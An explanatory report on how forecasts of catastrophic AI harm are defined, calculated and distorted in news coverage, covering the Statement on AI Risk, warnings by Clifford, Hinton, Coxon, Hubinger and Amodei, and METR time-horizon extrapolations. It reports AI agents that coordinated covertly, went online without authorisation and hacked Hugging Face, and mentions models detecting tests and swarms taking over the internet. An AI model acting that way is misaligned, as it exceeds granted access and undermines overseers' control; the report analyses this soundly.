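# How Public Timelines for Catastrophic AI Risk Are Formed and How Governments Respond

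## What a timeline for catastrophic AI harm claims

Since 2023, some senior AI researchers, heads of AI companies and government advisers have told the public that artificial intelligence could one day kill huge numbers of people, or everyone. Some of them give a date. A timeline is a claim about when an AI capability, or a harm from AI, will arrive, with or without a probability. Published timelines range from a couple of years to many decades, and experts' estimates of the risk differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Governments have had to decide how to respond to these claims.

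Some of that spread is disagreement about the future, but probably a good deal of it comes from people answering different questions. A complete warning has five parts: an event, a date, a probability that the event happens by that date, the conditions under which the forecast holds, and an action the speaker wants someone to take. An invented example is "If governments leave AI companies unregulated, there is a 5% chance that AI causes a pandemic before 2035, so they should start licensing those companies now." Speakers usually leave out some of these parts, and listeners fill the gaps themselves. A well-known case is the "two years" that British newspapers took from Matt Clifford, an adviser to the prime minister, in June 2023.

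### The event

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or the breakdown of society, with extinction as the extreme case. Extinction risk is the narrower chance that AI leads to the death of all humans. Forecasters need more precise definitions. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting exercise, defined a catastrophe as an event that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as one that left fewer than 5,000 people alive. Under these definitions, an event could kill several billion people without counting as extinction, so a person can consistently give catastrophe a much higher probability than extinction.

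Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found that people on both sides of the public debate use terms such as "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. Their examples include an article by Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. "Existential" is the most confusing of these terms, because philosophers such as Toby Ord apply it to a permanent collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia as well as to extinction. Swoboda and colleagues prefer to reserve the word for extinction, which is what most of the public argument is about, but a listener can't assume that a speaker uses it that way.

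The same problem affects p(doom), the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. People often quote it as a bare percentage, without defining doom, giving an end date, or saying whether the figure assumes that someone builds very powerful AI. In April 2023 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later worked at the US AI Safety Institute, estimated a chance of about 50% that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at about 20%, and either figure could be quoted as his p(doom).

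Swoboda and colleagues describe two main routes to extinction. In one, people cause it, by accident or with weapons that AI helped them make. In the other, AI systems pursue goals that conflict with human interests and nobody manages to stop them. Arguments about the second route typically assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, or superintelligence, which far exceeds them. Definitions of AGI vary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, reserves the term for AI that equals or surpasses people on "all or almost all cognitive tasks". Swoboda and colleagues require only good, roughly human performance across a wide range of tasks. A forecaster who uses the looser definition will tend to give an earlier date than one who uses the stricter definition,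 even if both believe the same things about the technology.

One reason some people expect superintelligence soon after AGI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe a current version in which each generation of AI adds to the research workforce, the larger workforce builds a better generation, and years of progress might shrink into months. They also name four things that could slow this process. Discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, experiments need computing power and data, some tasks may resist automation, and training a large model can take three months or more however good the researchers are.

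Loss of control is a state in which humans can no longer correct or stop AI systems. Bengio and colleagues specify that the systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) states in a note that even cases where nobody can regain control would vary in severity and would not always end in catastrophe. Other people use the term much more loosely. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called it "poorly defined to date", and on the loosest reading it covers a chatbot that gets round one of its guardrails.

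Whether an incident in July 2026 counts as a loss of control depends on the definition. OpenAI had assigned roughly 1,200 AI agents to work on cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. Chan and colleagues report that agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, accessed the internet without authorisation and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. This was clearly a loss of control under the loose definition, but under the one Bengio and colleagues use, it was a loss of control only if nobody had a clear path to regaining control of the agents. In February, Bengio and colleagues had judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of that kind, and had called its likelihood, nature and timing uncertain.

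### Four dates

Suppose someone starts a pandemic with a virus that an AI system designed. A forecaster could predict at least four different dates connected with that event. One person could hold all four of these invented forecasts at once.

| Date | Invented example | What would settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI gains the capability | "By 2029 an AI system will be able to design a pandemic virus." | Tests of the system |
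| Someone could first misuse it | "From 2030 a small group without expert training could get hold of such a system and use it." | Evidence about access, safeguards and the group's skills |
| The harm happens | "An AI-designed virus will kill a million people by 2040." | A count of the dead |
| The window for action closes | "Unless firms that sell DNA screen their orders by 2028, it will be too late." | Hard to say, even afterwards |

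An AI capability can appear long before any harm results from it. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 demonstration in which researchers repurposed a drug-discovery AI system to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents, some possibly deadlier than any known weapon. An attack would also require someone who wanted to carry it out and could make and release the compound.

AI companies can try to delay the first misuse. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers describe setting capability thresholds "at which misuse could occur", measuring how close a model is to them, and forecasting when it will cross them so that safeguards are ready in time. If the safeguards hold, models can reach those thresholds without the misuse occurring. Loss of control does not require a human attacker, but it also requires more than capability. Bengio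 and colleagues point out that a capable system would also need a tendency to act against people's intentions, and that the danger depends on how much access and permission its deployers have given it and whether it works inside something critical, such as an energy grid.

The window for action is the time a speaker thinks is left to put safeguards in place. Listeners most easily mistake its closing date for the date of the harm. The window can close before any other date in the timeline, as it does in the table. One reason is that safeguards take time to build. If a danger begins in 2030, work on a safeguard that takes three years has to start in 2027. Another reason is that people may notice the danger late. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes intervention as a sequence in which people detect a problem, understand it, decide and then intervene. Once others have acted on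 harmful outputs, or the effects have spread into other systems, switching off the source may prevent further damage but doesn't undo the earlier damage. The paper adds that automatic limits and precautionary shutdowns can work before anyone understands what went wrong, so the steps needn't always happen in order.

Chan and colleagues give or hint at several of these dates in their paper. They write that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI will automate months-long AI research projects by mid-2028, which is a capability date. They also mention a "potentially narrow window for action" but do not say when it closes. They list the marginalisation or extinction of humanity as an extreme possible result of losing control, again with no date. A hurried reader could combine the first and last claims into "extinction by 2028", which they did not write.

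### Probabilities, medians and conditions

A forecaster whose median date for AGI is 2050 thinks AGI is as likely to arrive before 2050 as after it (or never). She may well also give it a 10% chance of arriving by 2030. Someone who thinks extinction has a 10% chance of ever happening has no median date for it, because the probability never reaches 50%. Survey reports also use "median" to mean the middle answer in a group. If the median respondent puts the risk of extinction at 5%, half of the group said 5% or more, and some may have said 50%.

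A conditional forecast applies only if a stated condition comes true. Chan and colleagues, for example, forecast how quickly AI progress would accelerate once AI does all AI research. They use a quantity *r*, the returns to research effort, which compares the growth of AI research labour with the rate at which new discoveries get harder. Under full automation, progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below. They take central estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 from an earlier study of three subfields, and calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. That figure assumes full automation, a constant *r*, and no other bottleneck. If full automation never happens, the forecast will remain untested. A conditional probability must be multiplied by the probability of its condition to give an unconditional one. If there is a 40% chance of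 AGI by 2035, and a 10% chance of catastrophe given AGI by then, the chance of catastrophe by that route is 4%.

Probabilities over different periods also need converting to a common period before they can be compared. If a 10% risk over ten years is spread evenly, each year carries the same risk *h*, provided the event hasn't happened yet. The chance of getting through all ten years is (1 − *h*)¹⁰ = 0.9, which gives *h* = 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05% a year. Over two years the risk is 1 − 0.9^(2/10), or about 2.1%. If the same yearly rate continued indefinitely, the median date of the event would be about 66 years away.

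Someone can believe that the catastrophe is most likely more than half a century away and also that it has a 2% chance of happening in the next two years. A government might reasonably care more about the second belief. A 2% chance of an event that kills a million people has an expected toll of 20,000 deaths. If the government puts off all preparation for twenty years because the median is so distant, it runs a 19% risk of the catastrophe happening during those years.

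This calculation, though, depends on the 10% estimate and assumes the risk is spread evenly over the ten years, an assumption many forecasters would reject. If the danger depends on a capability that nobody expects before 2029, almost none of the ten-year risk falls in the next two years. It also matters whether the proposed action would lower the risk and what its downsides would be. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

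### The Statement on AI Risk

Extinction framing, the practice of presenting AI policy as a matter of preventing human extinction, entered mainstream politics with a signed 22-word statement that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released on 30 May 2023. The *Statement on AI Risk* says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ...".

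Roose (2023) reported in the New York Times article *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement by the day of its release. They included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak more freely about the dangers of AI, and the chief executives of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. US congressman Ted Lieu also signed. Meta's leaders were notably absent, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted.

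The sentence specifies an event (extinction) and a very general action (making its prevention a priority), but no date, probability or conditions. Somebody who put the risk at one in a thousand this century could sincerely sign it, and so could somebody who put it at one in two within ten years. The brevity was deliberate. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that he wanted to unite experts who might disagree about the particular risks or the remedies. Two months earlier, more than 1,000 people had signed an open letter with a specific request, a six-month pause in developing the largest AI models, but few of them came from the leading AI companies. The later statement may have won signatures because it was vague, or the companies may simply have disliked the letter's request that they stop.

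Critics answered that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as misinformation and bias. Swoboda and colleagues examined that argument premise by premise and found no evidence for its claim that such talk causes hype and investment in AI. One of these researchers works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter.

The statement also shows how a private estimate becomes something that a minister reads. A researcher starts with a rough probability, some idea of timing and several conditions. Hendrycks said that many people in the field voiced their worries only in private, and he described the statement as a "coming-out" for some industry leaders. The Center first showed the text to a few prominent experts. It then circulated at AI companies, where some employees signed it. The final wording left out any numbers or conditions the signatories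 had in mind.

The signatories had compared priorities, but some headlines compared the size of the risks, which is a different and much stronger claim. The Center for AI Safety titled its own press release "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", and Engadget ran *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war*. The German broadcaster DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) stayed closer to the text. News coverage also reintroduced a date. Roose reported that some people believed AI could cause society-wide disruption "within a few years" if nobody slowed it down. This conditional claim was about disruption, and it appeared in the same article as the word "extinction".

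Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, reposted the statement and wrote that the government was looking at it very carefully. The statement contained no estimate of how likely the danger was or how soon it might come, so officials who had to tell him either had to look to individual signatories, calculations from trends, or surveys.

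## Public warnings by senior figures and how they were reported

The Statement on AI Risk contained no timeline, but a week after its release British newspapers reported one from a television interview with an adviser to the prime minister.

### Matt Clifford, June 2023

Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who chaired the government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, was helping Rishi Sunak set up a taskforce on AI models. On 5 June 2023 he appeared on TalkTV's *First Edition*. The fullest account of what he said is a news agency report that The Irish Times published as *Sunak's AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons*.

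Clifford described two dangers. The first was misuse: he said people could already use AI to create "new recipes for bio weapons" or launch large cyberattacks, and that the models he expected in two years' time could bring threats that "could kill many humans – not all humans". The second, which he thought the statement's signatories had in mind, was an intelligence greater than ours, which he compared to a new species. He put a two-year timeline for computers to overtake human intelligence at the "bullish end of the spectrum". Asked for the percentage chance that AI would wipe out humanity, he said only that it was "not zero".

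Both dates are predictions of when AI would have a capability. Clifford expected that by mid-2025 models would be good enough to help someone kill many people, but he didn't say when anyone might use them to do it. The main reason he gave was the speed of recent progress, which he called "pretty striking" in remarks quoted by The National. He doesn't seem to have cited a test or a particular model.

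The Irish Times headline, about technology that could "help produce killer weapons within two years", stayed fairly close to this, but others didn't. The Independent's headline, *AI could 'kill many humans' within two years, warns Sunak adviser*, most naturally reads as saying the deaths could come within two years. McShane (2023), in *AI could become powerful enough to create weapons and 'kill many humans'*, a report for the radio station LBC, mentioned the capability in the headline but not in the picture caption, which said AI systems could kill many humans "within just two years' time". The National described the two years as the time "remaining for policymakers" to bring AI under control. Clifford had said something close to that, warning that if people didn't start thinking about regulation now, they would face very powerful systems in two years. That is a reason to start early, but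 he didn't say that starting later would be useless.

Verdict, a technology news site, went furthest, reporting that society might have "just two years to save the world", which readers could have taken as a deadline set by Clifford. It also reported that he gave a "zero" chance of AI wiping out humanity, when he had said "not zero", so readers could have concluded that he had ruled out extinction.

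Clifford later said that the headlines did not reflect his views, according to the IET, the British engineers' institution. On Twitter he wrote that the short-term and long-term risks were both real, but that there was "a wide range of views and a lot of nuance". He did not disown the interview itself, and the newspapers had some basis for their reading, because he had put "kill many humans" and "two years' time" in the same sentence. By then the headline version had reached Downing Street. Reporters asked the prime minister's spokesman about the warning the next day, and he replied that the government was "not complacent".

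### Geoffrey Hinton, 2023 to 2026

Hinton has given more dates and numbers than most people who warn about AI, and he has been unusually open about where they come from.

Geoffrey Hinton had just left Google, aged 75, at the start of May 2023. Fortune (2023) reported him telling a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that humanity's survival is in danger when "smart things can outsmart us", and that he had recently changed his mind about how well such systems could reason. He had previously thought that machines smarter than people were thirty to fifty years away, but that month he estimated five to twenty years and said he had little confidence in the figure. This was an estimate of when AI would reach a level of capability, and he had changed it because recent models had surprised him. Fortune (2023) reported the next day that he was receiving a request to talk every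 two minutes, and that he would share his views with the White House, Elon Musk and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

People most often associate Hinton with a probability of 10 to 20%, which he gave on BBC radio in December 2024 as the chance of AI wiping out humanity within thirty years. The figure is closer to an average of opinions than to his own estimate. In a question-and-answer session earlier in 2024, he had said that he personally thought the existential risk was above 50%. He used 10 to 20% because it took account of the people he knew who thought the risk was lower.

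Forecasters call a figure like Hinton's 50% an independent impression and one like his 10 to 20% an all-things-considered view. Adjusting for his colleagues' opinions is reasonable if they know about as much as he does, since some of their errors should cancel out. But if someone else then averages the adjusted estimates, some opinions are counted twice. Suppose three experts have independent impressions of 60%, 10% and 5%, which average 25%. If the first expert publishes 25% as his own estimate, and a journalist averages the three published figures, the result is about 13%, because the two lower opinions have been counted twice. Because Hinton's 10 to 20% already includes his colleagues' opinions, reporting it alone understates his independent impression, while reporting only the 50% omits that he chose not to rely on it.

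By 2026 he was warning legislators directly. In February he appeared before a Canadian Senate committee (Senate of Canada, 2026). On 16 September he spoke at a private briefing for US senators convened by Bernie Sanders. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) had announced the event in advance. The other speakers were Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack.

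According to NDTV Profit (2026), which relayed an NBC News report, Hinton was asked how long lawmakers had to act and said, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year." This estimate covers only the time left to act. To explain the urgency, he said that predictions for superintelligence had fallen from thirty or fifty years to ten or twenty, that "a lot of the researchers" were now saying a few years, and that AI had begun to design better AI. He also called the Hugging Face breach a "little Chernobyl".

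The one-year figure doesn't follow from any of these reasons. In the quoted remarks, Hinton didn't say which safeguards he meant or how long they would take to build. He also described predicted timelines getting shorter, but most of those predictions were other people's. His own range of five to twenty years, counted from 2023, starts in 2028, so "a few years" from 2026 is roughly the early end of that range. Other researchers' predictions seem to have moved towards his.

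Reports differ on where Hinton gave the warning. NDTV Profit placed the exchange inside the briefing, while *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (Fourlis, 2026), an article for the Greek edition of HuffPost, reported that he gave the warning on his way out. The session was closed, so outsiders can't check which account is right.

Mint, an Indian business newspaper, changed the meaning more. It reported that humans had maybe a year "to control AI", and that the shrinking forecasts were for human-level AI instead of superintelligence. The original "maybe a year" was the time Congress had to pass some rules, not a forecast of when people would die. Readers of Mint's version could easily think disaster was a year away, which Hinton's published figures don't support. His 10 to 20% over thirty years would come to less than 1% a year if spread evenly, though he probably wouldn't spread it evenly and may well have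 raised it since 2024.

### The Anthropic researchers, September 2026

Eight days before that briefing, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician and a much less senior figure, drew a far larger audience when he announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Scoop*, Mills's (2026) interview with Coxon for Axios, reported that the post had more than 115 million views by the following day.

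Two people who still worked at Anthropic publicly supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment science (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), said Coxon was correct and gave a figure of his own. Samuel Marks wrote that extinction could come "in the next few years". Coxon then gave several interviews in which he offered further dates.

| Speaker | What would happen | By when | Probability | Kind of date |
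| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coxon, on X | AI "could kill us all" | End of the decade | None given | Harm |
| Coxon, to the Wall Street Journal | Things "could be out of control" | End of 2027 | None given | Loss of control |
| Coxon, to WIRED | "Crunch time for humanity" | 2027 or 2028 | None given | Window for action |
| Hubinger, on X | AI kills all humans | About 2036 | Above 10% | Harm |
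| Marks, on X | Human extinction | "In the next few years" | None given | Harm |

Only Hubinger gave a probability. The others said "could", which is compatible with almost any probability above zero. Hubinger could agree with Coxon even though his own deadline was about twice as far off. His 10% risk over ten years, spread evenly, comes to about 4% by the end of 2030, so he could sincerely say that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His figure doesn't support reading Coxon's statement to mean that extinction by 2030 was likely.

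In the extracts in NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*, Hubinger also said that the risk from present models was low. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, and he said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for such a system. His figure is therefore the product of at least two probabilities, neither of which he published: the chance that superintelligence arrives within ten years, and the chance that it kills everyone if it does. His 10% could reflect a 50% chance of superintelligence and a 20% chance that it would be fatal, or the reverse. A critic who thinks superintelligence is decades away would dispute the first probability, while one who thinks alignment will turn out to be easy would dispute the second.

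Coxon made the same distinction between present and future systems. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reported his remark on CNN that "right now there's no risk of extinction", because current models could at worst damage infrastructure by hacking. His claim about the end of 2027 referred to "the most aggressive of these scenarios", which he thought the world was heading towards. Clifford had also mentioned the fast end of the range in 2023, but he identified it as the fast end and did not dwell on it.

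Coxon's original sentence is a claim about what other people believe, based on what he had heard at work. He said that executives and senior researchers toned down their language for the press and expressed fear in private, and that "crunch time" was a literal quotation from colleagues. Hubinger, Marks and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, all said Coxon was right, which makes his claim more credible. But they are a handful of people who chose to speak, and learning what AI researchers in general believe requires asking many of them. Coxon had also been at Anthropic for only four months. NDTV reported that he was leaving the company "after a three-year stint", but that included his time at OpenAI.

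News outlets mostly quoted the three men accurately but simplified their warnings in headlines and opening lines. BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026), a Reuters story, gave Hubinger's probability and his ten-year period, but its first sentence placed extinction in "the not-too-distant future". *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reduced the men's different dates to a warning that AI "could end humanity in the next decade", which kept Hubinger's period but omitted his probability. The International Business Times put 2030 in its headline but said further down that none of this was proof of extinction by 2030. Within days, dozens of members of Congress called for action, although one senior Democrat told Solender they thought Coxon was simply wrong.

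### Dario Amodei's "extra year or two"

On Saturday 12 September, four days after Coxon's post, the head of Anthropic called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for the industry to slow down (Amodei, 2026). His first reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that the Hugging Face incident had convinced him that a more capable group of agents, equally badly aligned, could have done catastrophic damage.

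Amodei wrote that if slowing down gave companies "an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability", and they used the time to advance alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk. This is the delay he wanted, though people could easily mistake it for a timeline. He didn't say when he expected models to reach those levels. If they would otherwise do so in 2028, for example, the delay would move that to 2029 or 2030. He also gave no figure for the risk before or after the delay.

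Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when others first proposed one. Models couldn't yet act coherently in the world or deceive anybody significantly, so researchers would have had little to study. He compared studying those models to investigating human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. On this view, a year of delay is more useful the closer AI is to being dangerous, as long as the delay comes before AI becomes dangerous. Someone who doubts that researchers will notice the danger approaching in time would prefer an earlier delay.

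The essay contains one real date. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That range, between March and September 2027, is for when agents could have this capability, and the harm he described is economic.

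The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reported this passage fairly accurately. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* opened with the researchers' claim that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, which associated Amodei with an extinction date he hadn't given. Its opening also softened his request, saying that companies "should consider" slowing down when Amodei had written that they "must".

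The main dispute about the "year or two" is over how much it would reduce the risk, and people who agree on when dangerous AI will arrive can still disagree about this. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the right choices could make the risks "very small", and rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting nonprofit, that getting the risk very low would take many years. He didn't believe researchers were a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence. America's lead over China is far shorter than the slowdown he had in mind, so he thought the slowdown would probably need an international agreement.

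The sequel also included a commitment that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making AI more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found this absurdly small. The Swedish mathematician had compared the first essay to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50, and he now thought 85 would have been a fairer figure. He supposed that six more generations of models might separate the start of full self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability, in which case the waits would total 84 days. A full year of waiting would take 26 such models. Amodei did present the wait as an experiment and a "first small step", so it shouldn't be taken as his estimate of what safety requires.

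### Where the numbers come from

All of these speakers reached their dates by judgement, and they drew on much the same material. Some of them also know things the public doesn't. Anthropic's staff can use models before release and see how much of the company's research is done by AI, so they are well placed to describe current systems. Coxon, for example, told Mills that models can now detect when someone is testing them and that this was "just a daily fact" of working with them. But extinction would depend on systems that nobody has built yet, and insiders have to extrapolate about those like everyone else. People who already take the danger seriously are also more likely to join a company whose founders left OpenAI over safety, so some of what Coxon heard from his colleagues may be what they believed before they joined.

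The speakers also draw on one another's opinions. Hinton averages his estimate with those of people he knows, and he supported his one-year window with what researchers were saying about superintelligence. Coxon reported his colleagues' opinions. Clifford was interpreting the views of the statement's signatories, who included Hinton. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks had all worked for the same company, and Hinton was partly passing on what researchers in the field had told him. A senator who heard about the first three one week and met Hinton the next might mistakenly think the four had reached the same conclusion separately. Their agreement is still evidence, but it's weaker than four independent opinions would be.

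Recent events influenced almost everyone's views. Hinton changed his mind in 2023 after seeing what new models could do. In 2026, Hinton, Coxon and Amodei all mentioned the Hugging Face attack in their warnings. Forecasters should update on news, but a vivid incident can shift an estimate more than it should, and none of the three said how much the attack had shifted theirs.

Daniel Kokotajlo's warning was more exact than most of these, with a fairly clear event, a date and a probability. Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project and used to forecast AI progress for OpenAI. On 30 September 2026, he told a Senate subcommittee that there was about a 50% chance that AI companies would automate the whole process of AI research by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He told the senators that the number was his personal guess.

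### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Amodei's company sells the technology he warns about, and he acknowledged in his first essay that people accuse the company of "hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture". If the warnings are marketing, they would make the product sound powerful, since an investor may conclude that anything able to end the world must be worth a lot of money. If they are regulatory capture, they would help bring in rules that the leading companies can tolerate but their competitors can't.

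Some circumstantial evidence supports both explanations, marketing and regulatory capture. The Indian Express noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published. In the newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto listed "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" among the interpretations in circulation, though he chose to take Amodei at his word. Quartz had said that an earlier Amodei essay about AI's dangers read like "a positioning statement". On capture, Amodei called on governments to make other frontier companies accept the embedded outside evaluators that Anthropic had volunteered for. He also wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A slowdown that applied to everyone would tend to preserve Anthropic's position at or near the front. The Global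 Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accused him of trying to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies".

The charge fits some speakers much better than others. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, and told Mills that he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns shares in OpenAI, but he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives and suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable, which would be unlikely to raise the value of either. Hinton left Google before he began speaking out, and Kokotajlo said he left OpenAI partly so that he could talk more freely. Hubinger still works for Anthropic and presumably has a financial interest in it, but his public statement that the company had no plan for aligning superintelligence would make poor marketing.

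The evidence is weaker for the company itself. Amodei wrote in the sequel that Anthropic had "at many points" given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, but he has an obvious interest in saying so. The sequel also opens with AI's great potential, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out great if everyone does their job.

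Giving up money is good evidence that a person is sincere but almost no evidence that he's right, because many sincere people have made large sacrifices for predictions that failed. Coxon also gained an enormous audience, which some people want more than shares. Critics who show that a warning is profitable haven't shown that it's false. Even a complete account of Amodei's motives wouldn't settle whether a swarm of agents could take over the internet by September 2027.

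How people talk in private could help to separate the explanations. If the warnings were mainly marketing, speakers should sound more alarmed in public than in private. Coxon reported that they sounded more alarmed in private, as Dan Hendrycks had when the Statement on AI Risk came out. Both men were campaigning for others to take the danger seriously, so their accounts don't settle the question. Internal messages and forecasts written before anyone thought of publishing them would be better evidence, but the companies hold most of those.

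## Dates calculated from measured trends

Kokotajlo called his 2028 date a personal guess, but forecasters like him start from a measured trend in what AI can do. They extend the trend until it reaches a level that would matter, then adjust the result for things the trend leaves out. They most often use the trend in time horizon, a measure that METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced in March 2025.

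### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR has assembled 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score automatically. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Models generally do worse on longer tasks, so METR fits a logistic curve to the results, roughly of this form:

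p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here *t* is the time a task takes a person, *p* is the probability that the model succeeds at it, and *k* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is *h*, because *p* equals one half when *t* = *h*.

The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, though people often misread it as the time an AI system can work on its own. Agents usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do. The people METR timed were new to the tasks, so METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can do whatever an experienced employee does in two hours.

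Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and suspected that growth had sped up in 2024. METR (2026) repeated the calculation in January with more tasks and got three different doubling times depending on which models it included.

| Models released | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
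| --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | About 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The 89-day figure is the most popular with people who expect AI to become dangerous soon, but it is also the most fragile. It relies on the fewest models, and it dropped from 109 days when METR changed its set of tasks. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper.

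By November 2026 the usual figure was about four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, gives that number and attributes much of the progress in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for correct answers. If growth sped up because companies were using a larger share of their computing power for this training, it may slow once they can't raise that share much further.

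### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when AI will be able to complete a month's work, or 167 hours, half of the time. In March 2026 METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, and estimated that its horizon was "at least 16 hours", with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Getting from 16 hours to 167 takes about 3.4 doublings (log₂(167/16)). If each doubling takes four months, that is 13.5 months.

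| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Months needed | Date reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 hours | 89 days | 10 | January 2027 |
| 16 hours | Four months | 13.5 | Spring 2027 |
| 16 hours | 196 days | 22 | January 2028 |
| 8.5 hours | Four months | 17 | August 2027 |
| 55 hours | Four months | 6 | September 2026 |

The choice of doubling time moves the date by a year, and uncertainty about a single model's horizon moves it by almost as much. The earliest date in the table has already passed. METR couldn't have confirmed that date with these tasks, because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

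*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the software industry, uses a more careful version of this method. It leaves out models with horizons above 16 hours, fits a straight line to the logarithm of the remaining horizons, and extends the line to find when horizons would reach a working day, week, month and year. It then resamples the models 10,000 times to get a range for each date. The paper notes that the true uncertainty is wider, because these ranges don't include uncertainty about METR's choice of tasks, and calls the dates an extrapolation "if the fitted trend continues".

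### From a horizon to an automated coder

Forecasters care about month-long software tasks because AI that can do them could do much of the work of building better AI. Such AI is the first big step in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025. The AI Futures Project has since updated the forecast, and its current milestone is the automated coder, an AI system that could replace all of an AI company's programmers.

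To put a date on that milestone, a forecaster has to judge what time horizon an automated coder would need, because nobody can measure it. A one-month horizon might be enough if programmers can split large projects into month-long pieces. A forecaster who thinks real projects are much messier than METR's tasks might require a horizon of several years.

Requiring a horizon of three working years instead of one adds log₂(3), or about 1.6, doublings, whatever the current horizon. This delays the date by less than five months if the horizon doubles every 89 days, and by about ten months if it doubles every 196 days. For example, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reads METR's chart as giving Mythos Preview a four-hour horizon at 80% success. If the horizon doubled every four months from that level in March 2026, it would reach one working year (2,000 hours) in about March 2029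 and three working years that September.

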